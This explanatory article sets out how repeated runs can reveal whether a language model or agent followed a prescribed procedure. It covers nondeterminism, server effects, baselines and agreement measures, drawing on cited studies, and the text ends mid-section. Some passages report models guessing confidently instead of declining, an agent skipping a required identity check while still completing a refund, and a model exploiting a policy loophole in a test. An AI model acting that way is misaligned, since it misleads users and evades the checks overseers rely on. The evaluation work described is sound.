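# Re-running a task to test whether a language model followed a procedure

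## What repeated runs can and cannot show

Re-running a task is a way to check whether a language model followed the method it was given. The tester gives the model the same input several times and compares the results. If the method is fully specified, the input determines the result, so a model that follows the method should return the same result every time. If the results differ, the model may be guessing. The check requires no answer key or access to the model's inner workings. It applies to single answers, such as a number or a label, and to agents, which are models that work through a task in a series of actions.

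People who take insulin match the dose to the carbohydrate in a meal, and some now ask an AI model to estimate the carbohydrate from a photo. In Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, Tim Street, an independent researcher who writes about diabetes technology, describes repeating this task in 2026 with 13 meal photos and four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. He sent each photo to each model more than 500 times, for a total of 26,904 queries. He used the same wording each time and the lowest randomness setting the models offer. He adapted the instructions from iAPS, an open-source system that automates insulin delivery, so they resemble what a real app would send.

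Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the carbohydrate in one photo of a paella ranged from 55 g to 484 g. For someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 g, that is a difference of 42.9 units, which Street calls a potential fatality. The plate held only one amount of carbohydrate, so the lowest estimate, the highest, or both must have been badly wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true amount.

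Another photo showed a cheese sandwich. According to the packet, each of the two slices of bread contained 20 g of carbohydrate, and cheddar contains almost none, so the true figure was 40 g. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated about 28 g in 510 queries, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.3%, so every answer was about 12 g too low. Both Gemini models also estimated about 28 g, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g and varied considerably. Without the packet, someone who asked Claude ten times would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

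Across the 13 photos, the median coefficient of variation was 2.4% for Claude, 8.4% for GPT-5.4, 10.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude varied least and was also the safest on the five photos for which Street had the best reference values, where none of its answers would have caused a dosing error of more than two units. But less variation did not always mean safer answers. GPT-5.4 had a lower median variation than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet 37% of its answers would have caused an error of more than two units, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four models and five photos are too few to show how closely consistency and accuracy are related.

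Street also asked the models to rate their confidence in each food item from 0 to 1, and the ratings were close to useless. Claude's ratings had a correlation of −0.01 with accuracy, and its estimates were worse on average when it reported high confidence (an error of 17.3 g) than when it reported lower confidence (9.1 g). He advises querying a model three to five times and looking at the spread. That would very probably expose the problem with the paella, but the sandwich would pass the check.

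### How a model produces an answer, and what counts as a run

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If the model assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter", and the software draws in proportion to those probabilities, about half of the repetitions will continue with "eggs" and half with "butter", and the text that follows may differ too.

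Temperature controls how much randomness enters this choice. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one increases the differences between them. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always give the same text. In practice, small differences remain. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic", and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to changes in how busy the server is. Some models do not let the user choose a temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the setting as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7, and a developer in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that GPT-5-nano accepts only the default value of 1. A re-run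 test therefore needs the same settings every time, but it cannot always use temperature 0.

Random sampling does not invalidate the test. A model that adds 17 and 25 at temperature 1 will still almost always write 42, because it assigns nearly all of the probability to that answer, though it may word its working differently each time. When the final answers vary between runs, the model's probability is spread over several answers, which should not happen if it followed a procedure that determines the result.

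Repeating an agent's run involves more than repeating one reply. An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, often called a harness, that lets the model call tools to do things like search a database or send an email. The model reads what each tool returns and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Simon Willison, a software developer, accordingly ties each run to one configuration, which can include the harness and the standing instructions as well as the model. A tester who changes any of these between attempts is comparing two systems instead of repeating the same test.

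A run is one complete attempt at a task by a model or agent, started fresh with the same input and settings. Asking again in the same conversation, a common shortcut, does not count as a fresh run because the model can read its earlier answer and may copy it, or may change it because the user seems unhappy. Anthropic calls a run a "trial". A run's trace is the record of what the agent did, including which tools it called, in what order and with what inputs.

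### Correct, stable, and produced by the procedure

A procedure is a stated sequence of steps that the model is told to follow to reach its result. A guess is an output that the model produced without carrying out the steps that should have determined it, even if the output is correct.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. In ten separate trials, it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies, spelled out the word, checked each letter and got the count right. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

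Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of declining to answer because of how developers score them. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. They make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). If they are right, a guess will usually look like any other answer, and the user will need evidence from outside the answer to recognize it.

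Scatter between runs is one such sign, but it directly measures only whether the answer is stable from run to run. People tend to confuse this with whether the answer is correct and whether the model followed the procedure. Street's second experiment separates these three properties rather well. For Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding*, he gave five models a week of glucose readings and insulin-pump records from each of three people and asked the models to recommend pump settings, making 1,950 calls in total.

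One of the settings was insulin sensitivity, meaning how far a unit of insulin lowers blood glucose. The three people used values of 91–163, 90–115 and 45, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended 49–51 for all of them. When Street asked two of the models for typical settings without supplying any data, they gave a sensitivity of around 50–60, and he concluded that the models were mostly reproducing textbook values. He then told the models what settings each person already used. For every user, every model changed its recommended duration of insulin action from 4–5 hours to the 9–10 hours that these people had programmed. The recommendations were now right in the sense that they matched settings the users had tuned for themselves with stable results, but they still did not come from the data. The finding is exploratory, because Street had only three users and had not registered this hypothesis in advance.

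The table sets these cases beside some invented ones.

| Case | Correct? | Stable? | Procedure followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 spells out DEEPSEEK and counts one D (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models repeat the insulin duration they have just read in the prompt (Diabettech) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro recommends nearly the same sensitivity for three different people (Diabettech) | Not for two of them | Yes | No |
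| DeepSeek-V3 answers 2 or 3 for DEEPSEEK (Kalai and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Invented: a model converts a sum exactly as instructed, with an exchange rate that is out of date | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented: a model guesses at a total, and one of its scattered guesses happens to be right | Once | No | No |
| Invented: a model has to name any invoice above €1,000, checks them all, and names a different one each time | Yes | No | Yes |

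The invoice case is possible only because the instruction leaves a choice open. If a procedure allows only one result per input, a model that follows it without slips will give the same result every time, and the re-run test depends on this. Estimating a portion of paella from a photo is a looser task, and two careful dietitians might well give different estimates. Street's first study therefore measures stability very thoroughly but provides less evidence about whether the model skipped steps.

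An agent can reach the right result without following the required procedure. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a customer-support agent that handles refunds. One check confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund has gone through. Another checks the trace for three required tool calls, which verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. An agent that refunded the right amount to the right person without verifying their identity would pass the first check and fail the second. Its adherence, meaning the degree to which the trace shows the steps that the procedure requires, would be poor on every such run, even if its results were consistent.

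Following a procedure can conflict with getting a good result. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged that it served the customer better than the expected solution would have. Whether such a failure matters depends on why the procedure exists. An identity check, for example, protects someone other than the customer in the conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses transcripts of its agent evaluations as well as counting successes, partly because a pass rate alone can hide bugs that stopped an agent from completing a task.

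Joshi and colleagues borrow a distinction from high-performance computing between external determinism, where the final results are identical across runs, and internal determinism, where the step-by-step traces are identical as well. An agent can return the same figure in ten runs while taking different steps each time.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Claude's estimate of the sandwich's carbohydrate content was extremely reliable but had poor validity. Re-running a task directly measures the reliability of the model's output. Whether the model followed the procedure has to be inferred, and that inference can be wrong even when the reliability figure is accurate.

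In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) used 20 pairs of meal photos, each pair showing one meal from two angles or in two arrangements. They sent every photo 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with fixed instructions and settings. They did not compare the estimates with true values, and they state that their conclusions concern precision only. They argue that the estimates scatter because a photo gives little evidence about salt or fibre, so the model's estimates of these rely on prior knowledge and fluctuate more than its estimates of energy. This explanation fits the pattern they found, but they could not see inside the models to confirm it.

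Re-running a task on identical input doesn't measure how much the output shifts when the input changes. If a model makes one estimate from each of two photos of the same meal, the expected squared difference between the estimates is the squared gap between the photos' average estimates, plus the variance of repeated estimates for each photo. Re-running one photo measures only that photo's variance. In the meal-photo tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o were about equally steady on repeats of a single photo, but GPT-5.1's average shifted more when the angle or arrangement changed. Re-running only identical inputs would have missed this difference.

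### What disagreement implies, and what agreement implies

A deterministic procedure always gives the same output for the same input, so if two runs on the same input return different outputs, at least one did not execute the procedure correctly. The difference does not show which run went wrong, or whether the model skipped the steps or attempted them and made a mistake. Matching outputs do not show that the model followed the procedure, because a model that copies a number from the prompt or tends to give the same wrong answer can also produce them.

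Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, shows how lopsided this makes the test. In an invented example, a tester gives a model 1,000 tasks and runs each one five times. The model follows the procedure on 500 tasks and guesses on the other 500. The five results fail to match on 5% of the tasks where it follows the procedure, because of slips and small variation from the servers, and on 70% of the tasks where it guesses.

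Disagreement then turns up on 25 of the tasks where the model followed the procedure and on 350 of those where it guessed, so 93% of the tasks with disagreement (350 of 375) involved guessing. Agreement turns up on 475 tasks where the model followed the procedure and on 150 where it guessed. Agreement is therefore some reassurance, but 24% of the tasks with agreement (150 of 625) still involved a guess. A tester who began at even odds that the model had guessed would move to 93% after seeing disagreement and to 24% after seeing agreement.

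If the guesses are more concentrated, so that five of them fail to match only 20% of the time, they agree on 400 of the guessed tasks. The probability of guessing after agreement is then 400 out of 875, or 46%, so the tester learns almost nothing from agreement. Disagreement is still informative, because the probability of guessing after it is 100 out of 125, or 80%, but it now occurs on only a fifth of the guessed tasks.

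Getting from one case to the other does not require an extreme change in the model. Five independent guesses all match about 30% of the time if the model's favourite answer has a probability of roughly 79%, and about 80% of the time if that probability is roughly 96%. If the model always makes the same guess, as Claude nearly did with the sandwich (assuming it was guessing), agreement raises the probability of guessing very slightly, to 51%, because a model that does the work will occasionally slip and give a different answer. Running such a task 510 times instead of five does not help.

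The test result multiplies the odds that the model guessed by the probability of that result under guessing divided by its probability under the procedure. With the first set of numbers, disagreement multiplies the odds by 14 (0.70 divided by 0.05) and agreement multiplies them by about 0.32 (0.30 divided by 0.95). With the concentrated guesses, agreement multiplies them by 0.84.

The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If a tester has reason to think that the model guesses on nine tasks out of ten, agreement between five runs lowers the probability of guessing only to 74%, or to 88% when the guesses are concentrated. Sometimes the starting odds alone are enough to establish that the model guessed. Two of the three people in Street's pump study did not log their meals, so nobody could work out from the data how much insulin they needed per gram of carbohydrate. Claude Sonnet 4.6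 said so in its reply but recommended a figure anyway, and no amount of agreement between runs could show that this figure came from the data.

The conclusion in this example depends heavily on the 5% figure. If the results had failed to match 35% of the time even when the model followed the procedure, disagreement would have multiplied the odds of guessing by 2 instead of 14, and the probability of guessing would have risen only to 67%. To interpret a disagreement, a tester has to measure how often results differ when the model does follow the procedure.

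## Finding out how much variation is normal

Results can differ between runs even when the model skips no steps. How often this happens depends heavily on the model, the service and the task, so a tester has to measure it instead of using the invented 5% from that example.

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted one model to judge another model's solutions to arithmetic problems. They decided in advance that the judge's replies to identical requests sent a day apart had to agree at least 99% of the time. The replies agreed 78% of the time, so the project ended before it reached its research question, even though every request had arrived intact and every reply had the right format. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the threshold was out of reach.

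*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that write web software, accidentally measured ordinary variation. It compares two setups that differ only after an agent's first attempt has failed, so the first attempts should have had identical results at temperature 0. But 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one setup and failed in the other. Overall scores move less than this because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a steady average score is poor evidence that individual results are steady. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

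### Random sampling

A tester can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0, where the service allows this, but should check that the program sends that setting. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the intended temperature was 0.3, but the program left the setting out of its requests to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3.

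Turning off sampling also removes some of the evidence that the re-run test relies on. Suppose a model is guessing between two answers, giving one a probability of 60% and the other 40%. At temperature 1, five runs would all agree only about 9% of the time. At temperature 0, on a perfectly repeatable server, they would always agree, because the software would pick the 60% answer every time. Joshi and colleagues object more broadly to deterministic output as a general goal because it hides how the model's probability is distributed.

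It therefore makes sense to run both the test and the baseline with sampling on, at the settings used in practice. Extra runs at temperature 0 help show how much of the variation has causes other than sampling.

### Arithmetic and server load

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

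A server normally processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it may group the additions differently when the batch size changes. The rounding in one person's request then depends on how many other people are using the service. This rarely matters unless two possible next tokens are almost tied, as "eggs" and "butter" were in the recipe example.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download and run. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the server's arithmetic routines to be batch-invariant, meaning the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. With the new routines, all 1,000 responses were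 identical.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had already shown that variation at temperature 0 was common. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and ran each combination ten times with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random number generator). Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but it didn't repeat its exact text in all ten runs for any question. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for only half of the questions. Longer replies tended to vary more.

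Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, since they had no access to the companies' servers. When they ran the smaller Llama-3-8B on their own machines without any speed optimizations, the variation disappeared. Later experiments have isolated the effect of server load. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only how busy a server was, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed.

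In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) asked models whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. The possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Suzuki ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on his own server and sent it requests from eight programs at once. With ordinary arithmetic routines, the label changed between runs for 5 of 70 prompts. With batch-invariant routines, all 350 outputs were identical between runs, character for character, but the runs took 18% longer.

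Other tests of such routines have gone less well. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used server programs. Three of the four configurations repeated exactly with the model Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. The test compared the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, and small differences in these need not change an answer. But Zhu and Zhang found that their own server's output was steady only under light load. Sending many requests at once increased disagreement 8.4-fold, despite the batch-invariant routines. Anyone who relies on a deterministic mode should test it with the model and load they expect to use.

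Deterministic modes can also be slow. Xin and colleagues measured existing ones taking 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as usual, but their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

### Cached computation and compressed models

Servers save time by keeping intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. This especially helps agents, because an agent resends the whole conversation at every step. Reusing saved results can change the order in which numbers are added, so the output may depend on what the server processed earlier.

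*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures this with 80 tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns. The temperature was 0, the seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time. With reuse switched off, a second pass reproduced every token of the first in all ten combinations of model, compression and server program.

With reuse switched on, the output often differed from the freshly computed version. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, it differed in 37.4% of tasks when the model's weights had 16 bits each. Quantizing the model, which compresses it by storing each weight less precisely, in about four bits, raised this to 82.5%. The increase largely disappeared when the same compressed weights went through the 16-bit routines, so most of it came from the way the server program calculates with compressed weights.

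These percentages compare two ways of computing one request, not successive runs. How often successive runs differed depended mostly on a second cache, in which the server program llama.cpp stores whole conversations by default. When the four-bit model repeated the 80 tasks, the results changed for 31 of them with this cache on and for only one with it off. In a separate set of 1,300 comparisons on school mathematics, caching changed 20 answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The cached version was right in 13 of those 20 cases, so there was no sign that caching made the answers worse overall.

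Someone who runs their own server can test for this by repeating a task at temperature 0 after a restart and again after the server has done other work. In this study a restart took 2.2 seconds, and turning off the second cache made responses 5% slower. The models were small and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial services.

Users of a commercial service usually cannot separate these causes, so they have to measure the combined effect. Suzuki also sent his 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments, made up of seven models through two services each. He repeated each prompt five times a day for two days. In 12 of the 14 deployments, the label changed for at least one prompt. On the first day, the number of prompts with a changed label ranged from 0 to 18 across deployments.

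The amount of variation also depended on the service and the day. Claude Haiku 4.5's full output changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's own service but on only two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels never changed within a day, but on one or two prompts they were different on the second day. A baseline measured on one service or day may therefore be wrong for another. Suzuki did not check whether the models had assessed the documents properly, so his figures may include guessing as well as ordinary variation.

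### Tools, data and searches

An agent's tools may return different results from one run to the next because a search index has gained a page, a price has moved, or an earlier run has altered a database. In the trace, the same call with the same inputs then returns a different output. Restoring the data before each run, or replacing live tools with ones that return fixed outputs, prevents this. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so changes in the tools cannot explain the differences it finds.

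An agent can make different decisions from run to run even when the data is frozen. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a working system that searches product documentation to answer questions. They asked it 739 questions ten times each and kept the model, tools, documents and settings the same. For each question, they knew one page that contained the answer. The system found that page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. For the 18.5% of questions where it found the page in some runs but not others, a single run could have shown either a success or a failure.

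Gupta and colleagues then compared every pair of answers to the same question. An AI judge rated 8,092 pairs, about 24% of the total, as not conveying the same answer. For each of these pairs, the researchers looked for the first step where the two traces differed. In 43.9% of the pairs, the traces first differed at retrieval, and almost half of those differences began with the number of parallel searches in the first round. In another 18.0%, the traces matched until the system wrote its answer, and 185 of these pairs contained directly contradictory facts. The exact shares depend on how different two searches had to be to count as different, and the researchers did not try other cut-offs.

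The instructions didn't specify how many searches this system should make, so a different number between runs is not evidence that it skipped a step. If a procedure did specify the searches, the same difference would help show whether the system had followed it. Such a procedure might also make the answers vary less, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested this.

When an AI judge grades the results, its decisions can also vary. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separates variation in the agent from variation in the grader by repeating whole runs and then repeating only the grading of saved traces. Over three complete repeats, the success rates of two models had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. Repeating the grading alone gave 0.95 and 0.79. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but some of the apparent variation in an agent may well come from its grader.

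### Runs that never finish

Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to operate a car's infotainment system and report whether its functions worked. They ran six tests five times each, and 4 of the 30 runs stopped without a verdict because they reached a limit on retries or steps. In five of the tests, every run that finished gave the same correct verdict, though two of those tests each had one run that did not finish.

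The sixth test was to switch on a Wi-Fi access point. Two runs did not finish, two reported a fault, and one reported correctly that the function worked. The finished runs therefore disagreed, although Azevedo and colleagues write that finished runs never produced conflicting verdicts. Counting unfinished runs as disagreements would make three of the six tests look unstable, while ignoring them would leave one.

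Variation between runs may come entirely from the service that runs the model. In the study of AI attackers, 39 of Claude's 100 runs ended because Anthropic's servers were overloaded and the program did not retry. These failures dominated the measured variation in Claude's behaviour. A tester should have the program retry after such errors and should report unfinished runs separately. Dropping them could make the model look steadier than it is, because the runs that fail may be the ones on the hardest inputs.

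### Instructions that leave a choice open

An ambiguous instruction can have the same effect as an open choice, such as the earlier request for any invoice above €1,000. One requirement in Suzuki's study was that "at least two meters should be included in this study", with at least ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 applied this to the precision studies in the document, which used ten meters, and answered "Satisfied". In another, it applied the requirement to different studies in the same document and answered "Not satisfied". The other three runs answered "Cannot determine".

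The requirement does not make clear which study it refers to, so this disagreement may be a false alarm. Careful reading could have produced it as easily as guessing. Suzuki did not test whether clearer wording would have prevented it. When an instruction is ambiguous, the results typically fall into a few groups, each of which fits a different reading. An agent may also call different tools depending on how it reads its task.

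Two people can check the procedure for ambiguity before any model runs it by carrying it out separately on the same inputs. If their results differ, the instruction needs a rule for the disputed point, such as how to round, which date to use, or which item to report when several qualify. If the choice doesn't matter, the tester can list all the valid results and count any of them as a match.

Some procedures contain a step that ought to be random, such as choosing 20 invoices for an audit. Results should vary between runs of such a step, so identical results are a reason to suspect that the choice wasn't random. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) describes asking six AI services for six numbers out of 49, 200 times each, and finds that their choices were concentrated. There are almost 14 million possible combinations, so the chance of a repeated combination in 200 fair draws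 is about 1 in 700. It is better to let an ordinary program make the random choice and give the model the result as part of its input. The remaining steps can then have a single correct output.

### False stability

Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which warns that setting the temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". Of Suzuki's 14 deployments, eight rejected a temperature of 0 and four ignored it. If a tester raises the temperature to reveal whether the model is guessing and the answers stay the same, the service may have ignored the setting.

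A service may also ignore a seed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that repeating requests with the same seed reproduced none of four replies from a hosted service but all 34 from a server the researchers controlled. The hosted service may have discarded the seed, but four replies are too few to establish the cause.

Stored answers are a more serious problem. A program between the tester and the model may save a complete reply and return it whenever it receives the same request, so ten matching answers could all come from one run. The caches in the previous experiments save only intermediate results, and the model still writes each reply anew. Warning signs of stored answers include replies that arrive almost instantly and long texts that are identical word for word at a high temperature.

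A tester can check for variation by asking for a 200-word story several times with sampling on. If the stories are identical, the service is probably returning a stored answer or using much less randomness than the tester thinks. Asking for a random number is less suitable, since models often give the same few numbers.

### A baseline protocol

The baseline should come from a control task that has one known output and that the model can be shown to carry out. If the real task is to add up the lines of an invoice and apply a discount rule, the control could use newly invented invoices of the same length, with a calculator tool so that the trace shows each calculation. The numbers should be new because a model might remember the answer to a familiar problem.

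1. Record the model version, the service, all settings, the harness and the data. Check the logs to confirm which settings the program sent, and restore the data before every run.
2. Have two people follow the procedure separately on a few inputs, and rewrite any instruction that leads them to different results. Move random choices into an ordinary program.
3. Run the control and the real task alternately, with the same settings, at different times of day and on at least two days. Include the story request as a check for stored answers.
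4. Compare the extracted results instead of the full text. Count unfinished runs separately, and if an AI judge does the grading, have it grade some saved results again.
5. Keep the control inputs for which the traces show that the model attempted every required step, including those where it slipped. The share of these inputs whose results do not all match is the baseline, and it replaces the hypothetical 5%.

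The control needs to be as long as the real task because small slips add up. If a model has a 1% chance of a slip in a one-step task, five runs will include at least one slip about 5% of the time. If the task has ten such steps, five runs will include a slip about 39% of the time. A tester who used the one-step task as a control for the ten-step one would mistake many ordinary slips for guessing. If runs of a control of the right length disagree that often, the tester should shorten the procedure or give the error-prone steps to a tool.

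## Comparing final answers

To compare a real task with its baseline, a tester has to turn each set of results into a number. The right calculation depends on the form of the answer. The tester can simply count labels, but two paragraphs can differ in almost every word and still mean the same thing.

### Exact match and the agreement score

A set of runs passes an exact-match test if every run returns the same result. The tester's program should first extract the result from the surrounding text and put it in a standard form, so that "€1,200" and "1200.00 EUR" count as the same amount. Exact match suits any procedure that determines a single label, number, date or name, and it needs only the answers from the service.

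The agreement score is less strict. It is the share of runs that give the most common answer:

agreement score = runs that give the most common answer ÷ all runs

If seven of ten runs return "approve" and three return "refer", the agreement score is 0.7. Whether a score is low depends on how many answers are possible. Ten tosses of a fair coin have an average agreement score of about 0.62, so pure guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce a score of about 0.6. If the model had to pick one of a thousand invoices, a score of 0.6 would mean that something was strongly steering it towards a particular invoice.

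Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, used a rule between the two. They asked open-weight models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model "sure" of its answer if at least nine replies matched. They treat this as equivalent to an oracle that succeeds 99% of the time, but the rule is looser than that. A model that gives its most common answer only 90% of the time would still pass in about 74% of sets of ten.

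Their results also show that the agreement score can depend heavily on temperature, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both the temperature and the model. On a general-knowledge test with four options per question, 53% of Llama-3-8B's answers were classed as sure at temperature 0.3, and 81% of those were right. At temperature 1.0, only 11% were classed as sure, but 94% of those were right. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed. At 0.3, 98% of its answers were classed as sure, and 81% of those were right. At 1.0, the figures were 94% and 83%.

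### From voting to confidence

The agreement score is a by-product of self-consistency, a method for making models more accurate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 replies to each question, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5%, with a single reply at temperature 0, to 74.4%.

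Voting works when wrong answers are spread out enough for the right answer to be the most common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still presents the method as standard, points out that this can happen even when the model is wrong most of the time. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win the vote with enough samples. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, that answer will win, and taking more samples makes this more likely. The guide's statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples can't be true for questions where a wrong answer is the most likely one.

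Wang and colleagues at Google hypothesized that correct reasoning leads to the same final answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. They compared this to a person who grows more confident in an answer after reaching it in several ways. Picking the most common answer already requires counting how many replies gave it, so researchers could easily use that count as a measure of confidence. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), for example, uses agreement among five replies to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

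In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to that reply, adjusted for length. PaLM's accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong replies. This helps explain why people found the vote useful, since how often an answer came up was a better sign that it was correct than the probability of a single reply.

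Self-consistency was designed to let the model reach an answer by different routes and then discard the routes, not to check whether the model followed a procedure. If a tester has prescribed one route, ten matching answers from ten different routes are a reason for concern, but the vote hides the differences between the routes. Anyone who uses voting in a working system should at least record the agreement score next to the winning answer, because the vote alone also hides disagreement among the answers.

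### Entropy over distinct answers

The agreement score ignores everything except the most common answer. Ten runs that split 6–4 between two answers score 0.6, and so do ten runs in which six match and the other four all differ. Entropy separates these cases. If pᵢ is the share of runs that give answer i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where the sum covers every distinct answer. Entropy is 0 when all runs match, and for n runs it can't exceed ln n, which is 2.30 for ten runs. The 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.67, and the more scattered set has an entropy of 1.23.

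These figures are in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, which gives a number about 1.44 times as large for the same entropy. Raising e to the entropy in nats gives an effective number of answers, which is easier to picture. This number is about 2.0 for the 6–4 split and 3.4 for the scattered one.

Entropy can be calculated from the same information as the agreement score, and the extra step is worthwhile when the pattern of disagreement matters. A split between two answers often comes from an ambiguous instruction, while a wide scatter looks more like guessing. Neither pattern is conclusive, so the tester should also read the answers.

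### Spread in numerical answers

Exact match treats 41 g and 400 g as equally different from 40 g. If the task is to estimate something, a tester usually wants to know how far apart the numbers are. The coefficient of variation, which Diabettech used for the meal photos, is

CV = s ÷ x̄

where x̄ is the mean of the results and s is their standard deviation. It has no units, so it allows comparison between a snack and a large dinner, or between tasks measured in grams and in euros.

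It also has some awkward properties:

- It needs a true zero. Temperatures with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C have a CV of 10%. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit have a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 3.6, which gives 5.3%.
- It becomes meaningless when the mean is close to zero, as it can be for a profit or a change in weight.
- One extreme result can dominate it. If nine runs return 100 and one returns 1,000, the CV is 150%, although the agreement score is 0.9.
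- It does not reveal clusters. If five runs return 40 and five return 80, the mean is 60, which no run returned. The CV is 35%, and nothing in that figure suggests that half the runs may have counted one portion and half two.

The lowest and highest results are worth reporting alongside the CV, as is a plot if there are more than a handful of results. The range shows the worst case, which may matter more than the typical case for an insulin dose, but it tends to widen as the number of runs grows.

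When a procedure fully determines the number, exact match, with a tolerance only for rounding that the procedure allows, is a better test than the CV. An invoice total that alternates between €1,200.00 and €1,201.50 has a CV below 0.1%, but at least one of the totals is wrong.

### Comparing text sentence by sentence

A longer answer may be stable in some places and not in others. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks one reply against several others to the same prompt. In one version, a language model judges whether each of the other replies supports a given sentence, and the basic score is

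sentence score = replies that do not support the sentence ÷ replies compared

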